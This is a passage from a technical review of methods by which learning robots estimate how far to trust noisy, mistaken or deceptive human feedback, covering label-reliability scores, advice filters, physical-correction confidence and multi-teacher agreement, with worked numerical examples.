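In the earlier record, the best action has two "right" and eight "wrong" labels, and here the only alternative has none. If the robot has already learned from the reward to favour the best action with 90% probability, C falls to 0.26 after one round and about 0.20 after two. If early bad luck has left that probability at 10%, C rises to 0.74 and then to about 0.80, so the robot trusts a teacher who is usually wrong. If the reward favours neither action, C stays at 0.5, as it would for Ruth's robot, which has no reward that shows where cups belong.

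The method combines estimates from many states to limit the effect of early mistakes. It gives more weight to states with many labels and to those where the robot has learned large values from the reward. It also gradually discounts old estimates, in case a teacher's reliability changes.

Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight teachers with C between 0.2 and 0.9, each labelling about a fifth of the actions. The robot's estimates of C converged on the true values, and it learned faster than a robot that assumed 0.8 for every teacher. In tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8 once the robot had learned the value. The researchers also suggest that operators could treat a low C as a warning, because it may mean either that the teacher is poor or that the engineers wrote the wrong reward function and the teacher is right.

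*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) is the most direct recent successor. Its robot keeps a probability distribution over each teacher's C, so it can represent how unsure it is after only a few labels. In Pac-Man, the researchers varied one simulated teacher's true C and compared this robot with one that always assumed 0.8. The robot with the fixed assumption did poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, so even a modest overestimate can hurt. The robot that estimated C did well at every value, although the other robot did better when the true value was 0.8.

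The starting assumption can also delay the discovery of a bad teacher. Erskine and colleagues began with a distribution equivalent to having seen 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. If a teacher is right 20% of the time, even a robot that could tell exactly which labels are wrong would need about 133 labels before its estimate of C fell below one half. In practice it would probably need more, because it judges the labels partly with that estimate, which is too high.

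The same method asks for feedback on the actions the robot is least sure about. In a medical simulator, a program learned to give insulin to virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using feedback from five simulated teachers with C between 0.3 and 0.9. It kept the virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range 60.6% of the time without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on random actions and 88.6% with feedback on uncertain ones. The results show that choosing which actions to ask about helps, but not how much learning C helps, because none of the three versions used a fixed value. Erskine and colleagues say that any real application would need to be tested against adversarial teachers.

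### Judging each label separately

A robot can also judge a label by comparing it with other feedback. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum had a simulated teacher divide a robot's movement into good and bad parts. Their algorithm infers a reward function from these parts, with a confidence factor that plays the same role as β. They set this factor to 200 when the feedback was flawless. When 40% of the labels were wrong, they tried values from 10 to 100 and found that lowering the factor could improve learning.

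They also suggested adjusting the factor for each action by how well its label agrees with other demonstrations, but they did not test this. This would help with an isolated mistake, but like any score based on self-agreement, it would penalise Ruth for changing her mind and fail to detect a consistent liar.

*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) instead filters out suspect labels before the robot learns from them, and it learned three tasks with up to 40% noise. Another approach estimates separate error rates for good and bad outcomes. This suits the generous teacher described earlier, who approves 90% of good actions and 60% of bad ones. If that teacher approves 75% of a robot's actions overall, about half of those actions were good. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to an automated judge that determines from a computer screen whether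 a software agent has finished its task.

Even small error rates can harm methods that reuse advice. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) describes a simulated learner that applies old advice in similar states if the advice passes a consistency check. The researchers found that the method, like others of its kind, remained sensitive to noise when they reduced the advisor's accuracy to 90%. Reusing advice more freely helped early in training, but later the learner kept following advice that no longer fitted and failed to settle on a good policy.

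A single C also averages over all of a teacher's feedback. If Ruth is always right about cups but only guesses about tools, and she labels both equally often, her C is 0.75. The robot will then give her feedback too little weight on cups and too much on tools. Yamagata and colleagues proposed estimating C separately for groups of states, and Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz built a method around the observation that feedback quality can depend on the state and the action.

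## Trust that depends on the situation

Using one number per teacher does the most harm when the teacher's mistakes are all in the same state. Suppose Ruth labels the robot's actions equally often in ten states. She is always right in nine of them and always wrong in the tenth, where a cupboard door hides part of the shelf from her. Her C is 0.9, so two wrong labels in the tenth state make the odds 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong action. Her reliability in the other nine states raises her C, which makes the robot learn the wrong action in the tenth state faster.

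Estimating trust separately for each state, or for each action in each state, avoids this problem but leaves the robot with much less feedback for each estimate. These methods therefore also use other evidence.

### Checking labels against rewards

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz introduced the REPaIR algorithm in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020) for teachers whose errors follow a pattern. In one of their examples, a person who does not know how far a robot arm's joints can bend may approve impossible movements near the joints' limits but give good feedback everywhere else.

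REPaIR works only if the robot also has a correct task reward, because labels alone cannot expose their own errors. The robot learns in episodes, which are separate attempts at the task, and adds up the reward at the end of each one. For every action in every state, it stores the highest total from any episode in which it took that action. It then gives each label a trust score between 0 and 1:

- For "right": trust = (best total with this action − lowest stored total) / (highest stored total − lowest stored total)
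- For "wrong": trust = 1 − the same fraction

The robot keeps a label if its trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses the label if its trust is at or below a lower threshold, and ignores the label if its trust is between the two.

Suppose the stored totals range from −20 to 90 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.35, the values the researchers used when they combined REPaIR with Advise. If the robot's best total in an episode with a certain action was 85, a "right" on that action gets a trust of 105/110, or 0.95, and the robot keeps it. A "wrong" on the same action gets 0.045, so the robot changes it to a "right". If the best total was 0 instead, a "right" gets 0.18 and the robot ignores it.

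Because the score uses the best total, it stays high for actions that waste time but still let the robot finish. If a detour loses two points out of 90, a "right" label on its first step gets a trust of 0.98. REPaIR is therefore better at catching labels that lead to failure than labels that lead to detours.

The researchers tested REPaIR in a simulation where a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A program gave correct labels in randomly chosen states, whose share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The researchers added REPaIR to Advise and to two versions of TAMER+RL, a method that learns to predict a person's feedback and gradually reduces its influence. They compared each combination, with trust fixed at 0.8, to the original method at ten settings, since a robot will rarely know the right one in advance.

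Adding REPaIR to each version of TAMER+RL matched or beat most of the ten settings at five of the six levels of feedback quality. Adding it to Advise did so at all six. The paper reports these results as 83%, 83% and 100%, which are shares of the six levels, not the share of labels repaired correctly. The benefit was clearest for Advise when 40% of the states had correct labels, and REPaIR beat all ten settings at that level. With perfect labels, REPaIR did worse than at least half of the settings for both versions of TAMER+RL.

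Reversing labels was less useful than the formula suggests. Advise with REPaIR received more reward than a robot without feedback only when at least 60% of the states had correct labels. The robot has to find good results by itself before it can tell that a label was wrong, and by then it needs the label less.

In a test on a real robot arm, the feedback came from an object detector. The arm moved its gripper over a 4 × 4 grid to find and grasp a cup, and the detector approved each move that brought the gripper closer. In a quarter of the states, the gripper completely hid the cup from the camera, which could produce wrong labels. The reward came from the gripper, which could not close fully when it was holding the cup. Over five runs, the average score was 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 for Advise with C at 0.8 and 1,027 with C at 0.2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).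 The test shows that the method can run on a real arm with an unreliable sensor, but it provides no evidence about human teachers.

### Three reasons to doubt a piece of advice

Scherf, Turan and Koert applied a similar idea to action advice in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm, LUNAA, gives each piece of advice three scores between 0 and 1.

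The first score is for consistency. In each state, the robot stores the last ten actions that the teacher recommended and calculates:

consistency = max(0, (share of stored advice that names this action − 0.5) / 0.5)

An action scores 0.6 if eight of the ten name it and 0 if five do. If all ten name it, it scores 1, the highest possible value, even if it is the wrong action. The first piece of advice in a state also scores 1, since nothing contradicts it yet.

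Storing only ten pieces of advice lets the robot adapt when someone changes their mind, though slowly. If Ruth recommends the low shelf ten times and then switches to the high cupboard, the cupboard's score stays at 0 through her first five new corrections and reaches 1 with the tenth.

The second score, retrospective optimality, uses the same fraction as REPaIR. It takes the best total the robot has earned in an episode with this advice and compares it to the best and worst stored totals. The score becomes useful once the robot has found a better way to do the task than the teacher's.

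The third score comes from behavioural signs that the teacher is unsure. One cue is response time. Its score falls from 1 to 0 as the time rises from a lower limit to an upper one. For example, with limits of 2 and 10 seconds, an answer after 4 seconds scores 0.75. The other cue is how much the teacher's face moves before they answer, which software measures from video. More movement gives a lower score. The researchers tried two ways of combining the cues and found that a simple average was more robust.

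LUNAA then takes the lowest of the three scores:

trust = min(consistency, retrospective optimality, behavioural cues)

If the scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75, trust is the lowest score, 0.6, and the robot rejects the advice with a probability of 40%. One low score is therefore enough to make the robot doubt the advice, so a misleading score can make it reject good advice. As training continues, the robot's confidence in its own policy rises on a fixed schedule, and the probability of rejection is never lower than this confidence.

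The researchers first tested LUNAA in a small grid world, where a program advised the robot how to reach a goal without walking into a fire. The advice lasted for 20 episodes and was right in every state except one. In that state, the program either picked one of three bad moves at random or recommended the same bad move every time. A comparison robot used only its rising confidence in its own policy and had no separate trust for each state.

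When the bad advice was random, the robot that used both consistency and reward history learned faster than either the comparison robot or a robot without advice. When the bad advice was always the same, it had no advantage over the comparison robot, and both learned more slowly than the robot without advice. The consistency score could not help, because a move the teacher recommends every time always scores 1. The reward history could cast doubt on the advice only after the robot had found a better route.

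Adding behavioural cues solved this problem in the simulation, and the robot learned faster than all the others. But the researchers had programmed wrong advice to look uncertain 95% of the time. When they made it look certain half of the time, the robot learned more slowly than it would have without a teacher. When correct advice looked uncertain half of the time, the robot still learned faster than without advice.

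### What hesitation reveals about human errors

These cues help in practice only if people look unsure when they are wrong. Scherf and colleagues investigated this with 28 people who advised a robot on sorting objects into boxes. The right box depended on an object's weight, which participants could not see but the robot could measure after lifting the object.

In the first two parts of the study, the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching labels. The researchers did not explain the sorting rule, so participants were likely to assume incorrectly that colour mattered. They gave good advice about approaching and grasping objects but were often wrong about which box to use.

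The researchers then trained the robot's algorithm on recordings of this advice. The algorithm learned faster using consistency and reward history than it did with the comparison method or without advice, so the approach can help with real human errors. However, the design may have made these errors easier to detect, because the robot's description of each state included weight and position but not colour. Someone who consistently matched colours would therefore have seemed to recommend different boxes in the same state.

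Response times reflected participants' doubt, which did not always coincide with their mistakes. In the first part, participants never learned whether the robot had chosen the right box. Their median response time was 1.60 seconds for advice about boxes and 1.81 seconds for the other steps, so they were slightly faster on boxes, even though they made more mistakes there. In the second part, they saw the result of each attempt and became slower to advise on boxes than on other steps.

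In the third part, the researchers told participants that weight mattered but not where the boundaries between light, medium and heavy were. The median response time was 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. A robot could use this difference to avoid relying on guesses. It could not have used response times to detect the false belief about colour, because people did not hesitate over it.

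The facial signal was weak. Scherf and colleagues excluded seven participants with beards because the software could not read their faces reliably. Faces moved slightly more when people sorted unfamiliar objects, but the score based on this movement classified most advice as certain and did not clearly separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. They thought they saw a connection in the recordings, so a better measure might work. They also point out that uncertain advice is not always wrong, and a careful teacher who thinks before answering would lose trust under this rule.

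### Would a deceiver hesitate?

A visitor who deliberately sends cups to the wrong place isn't unsure about the advice, so the cues would reveal the deception only if lying itself made the visitor hesitate.

Lying should take longer than telling the truth, because a liar has to remember the truth, hold it back and say something else. In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found that lies took much longer than truths in computer tests, with an average difference of about one standard deviation (d = 1.05). They argue that such measurements work best when people answer as fast as they can and each person gives about 20 answers of each kind. Two earlier meta-analyses of more natural interviews found almost no difference (d = 0.02 and 0.13). People can also use countermeasures that make the computer tests less effective.

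Practice makes lying faster too. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) asked 42 students yes/no questions about what they had done that day, and the colour of the answer options indicated whether to lie. Before training, lies took about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds longer than truths. After one group practised lying in response to a particular set of questions, the delay was 0.02 seconds for those questions but still 0.18 seconds for others. A visitor who recommends the same wrong shelf for every cup is repeating one lie, so their delay may shrink in the same way.

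Lying is harder when a question is unexpected. In *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* (2024), liars took 5.90 seconds on average to answer unexpected questions, compared with 1.72 seconds for honest people. For expected questions, the times were 1.36 and 0.77 seconds. If a robot keeps asking where the next cup goes, the visitor will expect the question. The robot could ask the visitor to explain the choice instead, but a slow answer wouldn't necessarily indicate a lie, because honest people also took more than twice as long when a question was unexpected.

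In *Jumping the gun* (Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger, 2017), a security officer in a virtual airport asked people about their belongings. Liars answered faster when they lied than when they told the truth.

Even a typical delay might be too short to affect LUNAA's estimate of certainty. In the sorting study, Scherf and colleagues set the lower limit at the participants' mean response time, so any answer faster than average counted as completely certain, and an extra 0.2 seconds would often have made no difference.

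Researchers have also built lie detectors for robots to use. In *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?*, Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues (2019) showed people short films of robberies and then had a human and a humanoid robot question them. According to the review *Deception detection with machine learning* (2023), their system had an area under the curve of 0.74. Given one lie and one truth, it would therefore rate the lie as more suspicious 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

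None of these studies involved people teaching a robot a task. They suggest that behavioural cues might catch someone who makes up a lie on the spot but would often miss someone who prepared it. A visitor with a prepared lie could score 1 for consistency and close to 1 for behaviour. LUNAA would then depend entirely on the reward history, and Ruth's robot receives no reward for choosing the right shelf.

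### Filters for single labels

The most fine-grained approach is a filter, which checks whether each label fits what the robot has learned from the rest of the feedback.

In *CANDERE-COACH*, a neural network first learns to predict right/wrong labels from a small set of accurate ones, about 25 to 40 in a pole-balancing task. It then ranks the labels in each new batch by how well they match its predictions. If engineers expect 30% of the labels to be wrong, the robot keeps the 70% that fit best and reverses some of those that fit worst. The method assumes that the engineers know the error rate and that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The teacher in the experiments was a program that met both conditions. When 30% of the labels in the starting set were also wrong, performance began to decline.

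*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters a teacher's choices between two behaviours. The robot calculates p, the probability its current reward model gives to the teacher's choice, and measures the mismatch as −ln p. It keeps the choice if the mismatch is below a threshold that changes during training. It reverses the choice if the mismatch is above 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), meaning the model gave that choice a probability below 1 in 1,000. It ignores choices in between.

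When a program made random errors in 30% of its choices, a simulated robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. Without the reversal step, RIME succeeded in 51% of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students made 100 choices to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function that experts had written, but RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is one of the few tests of a filter with real human errors. But some of the disagreements may have been differences in taste, because the researchers told the students only that the robot should do backflips.

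These filters rely on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If most labels are right, the ones that fit badly early in training are probably wrong. The same rule can fail when someone changes her mind. If the robot is more than 99.9% sure that Ruth prefers the low shelf, then the first time she chooses the high cupboard, RIME will reverse her choice and count it as further support for the low shelf. A filter that has learned from a consistent liar could treat an honest correction in the same way.

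More recent work has tried to make filters depend less on their own early predictions. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models at once. Each model selects the 60% of choices that best fit its predictions and passes them to the next model for training. This makes each model less likely to keep reinforcing its own mistakes, although an error in most of the labels could still affect all three. *TREND* therefore adds one to three expert demonstrations to guide the training. With 40% of choices reversed at random, the method succeeded in up to 90% of attempts on simulated robot-arm tasks.

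Random errors may be an unusually easy test. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with a programmed teacher whose errors depended on the behaviours it was comparing. The table shows the average total reward in two simulated walking and running tasks when 30% or 40% of the teacher's choices were wrong.

| Where the teacher makes errors | Cheetah, 30% | Cheetah, 40% | Walker, 30% | Walker, 40% |
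|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 473 | 309 | 363 | 120 |
| When the behaviours use very different amounts of force | 440 | 114 | 625 | 271 |
| When the robot's reward model is least sure | 182 | 2 | 498 | 113 |
| When the behaviours are similar and the model is unsure | 295 | 0 | 369 | 170 |

In the cheetah task, every pattern of errors in the table was harder for RIME than random errors. Results in the walker task were mixed, and errors linked to force were easier than random ones, perhaps because the filter could learn that pattern. Filtering did not reliably improve on methods without a filter. In the cheetah task, RIME failed to come first against three such methods in 94% of cases across the error types and rates tested.

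The number of errors can matter less than where they occur. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model as the teacher in the pole-balancing task. It chose wrongly 46% of the time, but the robot still learned the task because most of the mistakes came in choices between nearly identical images. When errors were random but equally frequent, the robot failed completely. A robot that judged this teacher by overall accuracy would have rated it almost worthless.

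Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, look for signs of unreliable feedback in the learning process itself. Their system monitors how much the robot's policy shifts and how its uncertainty fluctuates, and converts these measurements into a trust score between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies each learning step by this score, so it learns less from doubtful feedback without permanently discarding it. In a simulation, trust fell when the rewards were corrupted and gradually recovered once they were correct again. This would suit a teacher who is temporarily unreliable. The researchers do not claim that the system would work against an adversary who adapts to it, and even a simple, consistent lie might go undetected if it lets the robot learn smoothly.

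## Physical corrections the robot cannot explain

A push gives a robot more information than a right/wrong label does, because it has a direction and a force. If a person's push makes little sense under any goal the robot can represent, the person may care about something the robot has no feature for. The robot can then learn less from the push instead of fitting it to one of those goals.

### From a push to a preference

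Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, developed an early method for learning from a push while the robot is still moving, and Losey and colleagues later extended it. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, compares the features of the two paths and changes each feature's weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

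It then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

Suppose one feature is the cup's average height above the table, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its weight starts at 0, so height makes no difference to the reward. Ruth presses the robot's arm down, which lowers the average height from 0.6 to 0.4. With a step size of 5, the weight becomes 5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −1, so lower paths now earn more reward.

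The robot learns a weight and not just a path, so it would carry a false lesson over to new situations just as it does a correct one. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes a robot closer to one table, and the robot then also moves closer to a second table.

A robot can easily learn a false lesson from a correction it cannot explain. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup at an angle and has no feature for tilt. Ruth turns the gripper until the cup is upright, and the arm sinks a little as she does so. The average height falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the robot's weight on height becomes −0.5. The robot now carries the cup lower but still at an angle. If the arm happens to rise the next time she straightens the cup, the robot learns the opposite preference.

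Even when the robot has the right features, few people can change just one of them by pushing an arm with seven joints. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a rule that updates only the feature most closely related to the push. This can filter out accidental changes, but it would not help Ruth here, because if height is the robot's only feature, the rule will update height.

### Situational confidence

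Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that a robot should first estimate whether it can explain a push. They later called this estimate situational confidence. Their method assumes that people don't waste effort, so someone who wants the arm lower will push it mainly downward.

Ideally, the robot would consider every possible goal and compare Ruth's push with the best push for that goal. If a much better push exists for each goal, none of the goals explains what she did. This comparison takes too long while the arm is moving, so the researchers use a shortcut. The robot works out the least effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and then estimates β:

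β = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − least effort for the same change))

Effort is the sum of the squared torques that the push causes at the joints, k is the number of joints, and λ is the penalty for each unit of effort. All the pushes in this comparison produce the same feature values, so they have the same task reward whatever the weights are and differ only in effort.

For an arm with seven joints and λ set to 1, β is 7 if Ruth presses the arm almost straight down with an effort of 10 when 9.5 would have been enough. If she straightens the cup with the same effort, β is about 0.4, because a gentle press with an effort of 1 would have lowered the arm just as far.

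The robot then converts β into a probability that the person meant to change a feature in its model, and multiplies the weight change by that probability. The researchers based the conversion on recorded pushes where they knew what each person was trying to correct. If the probability is 0.9 for the downward push, the weight falls by 0.9 instead of 1. If it is 0.1 for the straightened cup, the weight falls by 0.05 instead of 0.5. The error from straightening the cup is much smaller, but ten such pushes in the same direction would add up to the original error.

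If features change in proportion to force, the formula also cuts β to a quarter when a person pushes twice as hard in the same slightly wrong direction, because the push wastes four times as much effort. Yet in the shape-placing study described earlier, people who pushed harder tended to be slightly more precise.

### Tests with people

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. With demonstrations, the robot has time to consider many goals and values of β together. The method fixes the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same probabilities.

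Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

| Instruction to participants | Did the robot have this feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high confidence, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
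| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every goal |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" when the path also happened to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, but the right goal from all 12 |

The table task was difficult because of how the researchers had defined the feature. Under that definition, the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their sensible movements looked poor.

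The results from the different starting position are more worrying. These participants followed their instructions honestly, yet the robot was highly confident in the wrong goal because avoiding one thing happened to mean avoiding the other. Confidence fell when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, because some people had ignored the laptop. Varied demonstrations can therefore expose a mistake that a single demonstration may not.

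To test physical corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm once per movement to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The robot did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β would have been if the robot had known some of the features but not others. β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). It was close to 0 for pushes the robot could not explain but varied widely for those it could, so the robot would also have given little weight to some good corrections.

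A third group of 12 people taught the robot while it was learning. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the feature it needed in one task but not in the other. Each participant saw the desired movement first and then taught the robot with both a fixed β and an estimated one.

When the robot lacked the feature, its final behaviour was significantly closer to the desired movement with an estimated β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did not noticeably slow useful learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly, which makes sense because ignoring a push about tilt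 doesn't teach the robot to hold a cup upright.

Bobu and colleagues note that β may be low because the robot lacks a feature or because its model of how people push is wrong. Adding features may not solve the problem, since a more flexible model can fit almost any single push. They suggest that a robot with low confidence could ignore the push, ask for clarification or switch to a richer model.

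### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person neglects it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied this problem in demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at a different distance each time, even though the distance matters to them.

Their model gives each feature its own β, which represents how carefully the person attends to it. Only the product of β and the feature's weight affects the demonstration. If β is 0 for distance to the laptop, a weight of −4 produces the same behaviour as a weight of 0, so the robot cannot tell whether the person wasn't attending to that distance or doesn't care about it.

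The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person that it is unsure about them and asks for new demonstrations. A language model first estimates which features are likely to matter, so that the robot avoids pointless questions. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing what the robot was unsure about than with no guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour.

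This method treats consistency as a sign of care. If a visitor passed the cup directly over the laptop every time, the distance between them would hardly vary, so the robot would have no reason to ask about it.

### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

Situational confidence is estimated for each correction, whereas *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) tracks how sure the robot is about each weight. It uses a Kalman filter, which combines a current estimate with new, noisy measurements. If someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop near a table, the robot may conclude that it should avoid both. The filter can record that the robot is fairly sure about the laptop but unsure about the table.

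The weight update stays almost the same, but the step size now depends on uncertainty. In the simplest case, with one weight and a feature that changes in step with it, the rule is:

step size = uncertainty / (uncertainty + expected noise in the push)

If uncertainty and noise both start at 1, the first step is 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4, because each push makes the robot more certain. Shrinking steps suit a stable goal, but they make the robot slow to adapt when Ruth changes her mind. The filter adds a little uncertainty between pushes to allow for drifting preferences. If it adds 0.1 each time, the step size settles at about 0.27 instead of shrinking towards zero.

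Losey and O'Malley use the uncertainty in two ways. While learning, the robot can choose a starting position or virtual scene where a correction would be most informative. When nobody is there to correct it, it can plan for the worst plausible weights, for instance by staying away from the table until it has learned more.

In a test of the filter, a simulated person corrected only the worst point of each path. These corrections violated the filter's assumption about random noise, but the robot still learned faster than one without the filter. Choosing informative scenes helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and was unsure about the other. However, every correction in these simulations was an improvement.

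The filter would be less useful with a deceptive teacher, because its uncertainty falls after a push regardless of what the person did. The robot can calculate the new uncertainty before the push, and it uses this calculation to choose informative scenes. Ten pushes that contradict each other would therefore leave it about as certain as ten that agree.

### Reshaping the learning rule

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) changed the learning rule itself so that imperfect pushes would still lead to the right weights.

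They begin by asking which updates bring the robot's estimate closer to the truth. Suppose the true weight on height is −1 and the robot's current estimate is 0. Any change between 0 and −2 reduces the error. A change of −2.5 overshoots and increases the error, and any positive change also increases it. The researchers call the set of pushes that reduce the error a basin of attraction, and they aim to enlarge it.

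To do this, they add a correction to the original update. A neural network learns this correction in advance from simulated people, who have a range of likely preferences and make random errors. For example, a designer might specify that people usually want the arm either to avoid a laptop or to go straight to its destination. The network then learns to correct the updates so that similar pushes lead towards the same one of these two preferences, even if some pushes are too hard or slightly off course.

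In a simulated arm task, StROL did significantly better than earlier methods, even when random noise and systematic bias both rose to 50%. It did no better than those methods when the designer's list of likely preferences was wrong.

Mehta and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm three tasks by pushing it. They compared StROL with situational confidence and with the rule that updates one feature at a time. With StROL, people spent significantly less time correcting the arm, and its final behaviour was closer to what they had tried to teach. With the other methods, some people kept pushing for a long time without much success, and others gave up after a few corrections.

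The comparison favoured StROL in one respect, because its training had included the preferences for two of the three tasks. The robot had features for everything that people had to teach, so the study did not test the missing-feature problem that situational confidence addresses. The study still suggests that a robot that ignores pushes it cannot explain may learn very little from a clumsy but honest teacher.

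StROL has little protection against a teacher who pushes the wrong way on purpose, because it limits its learned correction to the size of the original update. With a single weight, the correction can at most cancel or double the update, not reverse it. Without this limit, StROL could shift what it learns from every teacher towards the preferences the designer expected, and Ruth could not teach it anything unusual.

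### A misleading push can look perfectly clear

Suppose Ruth wants the robot to carry cups high, out of her grandson's reach, but the visitor presses the arm straight down. The visitor's effort is 10 and the least possible effort is 9.5, so β is 7, the same as when Ruth did want the arm lower. The robot makes nearly the full update in the wrong direction. When Ruth straightens a tilted cup, β is only 0.4, so the robot gives her honest correction far less weight than the visitor's misleading one.

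The weights cancel out of the comparison, so β measures how efficiently someone changed a known feature, not whether they should have changed it. Situational confidence would give little weight to a visitor who shakes the arm at random, but it wouldn't protect against one who pushes efficiently towards the wrong goal. This conclusion follows from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it with deceptive people.

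The closest evidence is the experiment in which honest people steered the robot away from their own bodies, but it confidently learned to avoid the laptop. This confirms that a robot can be highly confident in a wrong goal if that goal fits the movement.

Comparing several people's corrections might reveal a conflict, but it would not show who caused it. In the laptop experiment, β was 100 for the best single demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. If the robot used a single β for everyone and the visitor's pushes contradicted Ruth's, β would fall in the same way, and Ruth would lose influence along with the visitor.

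### Assumptions in the newest work

Research from late 2026 gets more information out of each correction but still relies on the person acting in good faith. In Ngui and colleagues' scene-editing method, the robot repeats the same path in virtual or augmented reality while the person moves objects until the path becomes acceptable. Because the path stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable. People can also alter an object, for example by replacing a full cup with an empty one.

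Unlike situational confidence, this lets the robot learn a feature it lacks. In one test, the researchers taught several models to avoid a laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup. An older method that could not represent whether a cup was open learned the same rule for open and closed cups. Two of the new models made almost no error with the closed cup. But a dishonest teacher can use a clear signal as effectively as an honest one. If the visitor moves a vase to suggest that the robot should avoid it, the robot will have no other explanation to consider.

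Wang and Fitzgerald treat each correction as an improvement. Their most successful account of timing also assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the person stepped in. They turn each correction into many small comparisons. Thirty are between points on the corrected path and matching points on the abandoned one, and others are between successive moments before the correction, a tenth of a second apart. The learned values predicted the timing of corrections with an average error of about a second, and they also worked for people whose corrections were not used in training.

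With a deceptive teacher, the same procedure would turn one misleading correction into many false comparisons. If the visitor interrupted a good movement after five seconds, a single push would produce about 80 of them. The researchers could not study this with their data, because their participants expected to earn more if the robot succeeded.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) relies less on the person being right. The robot uses human corrections to learn which combinations of joint movements are worth adjusting and by roughly how much. It then tries adjustments within those limits and learns from a task reward instead of copying the corrections. Misleading pushes could still misdirect its search, but they could not make a failed attempt count as a success.

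## Trust scores for several teachers

A separate trust score for each person could keep the visitor from reducing Ruth's influence, but the robot then has to find out who is right. Yamagata and colleagues' method checks each teacher's labels against a task reward. If that reward is missing or too rare to be useful, a robot can compare the teachers with each other.

### Using agreement in place of a known answer

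Suppose Ruth, Daniel and the visitor each tell the robot whether the cups in the dishwasher are clean. Ruth is right 90% of the time, and the other two are right 60% of the time. The robot doesn't know these figures or which cups are clean, but it can count how often people agree.

If their errors are independent, Ruth and Daniel agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58% of the time. Ruth and the visitor also agree 58% of the time, and Daniel and the visitor agree 52% of the time. The robot converts each rate into an agreement score, 2 × rate − 1, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three scores are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Ruth's accuracy follows from the two scores that involve her, divided by the one that does not:

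accuracy = ½ + ½ × √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.9

The robot has worked out how reliable Ruth is without being told any of the correct answers. However, the agreement rates would be the same if Ruth were right 10% of the time and the others 40%, so the robot has to assume that most teachers do better than chance. It also needs a lot of answers, because with only 100 cups, Daniel and the visitor could easily agree on 47 instead of the expected 52, and the formula would then require the square root of a negative number.

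The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), for patient records in which clinicians had given conflicting answers. It usually starts from a majority vote and then repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

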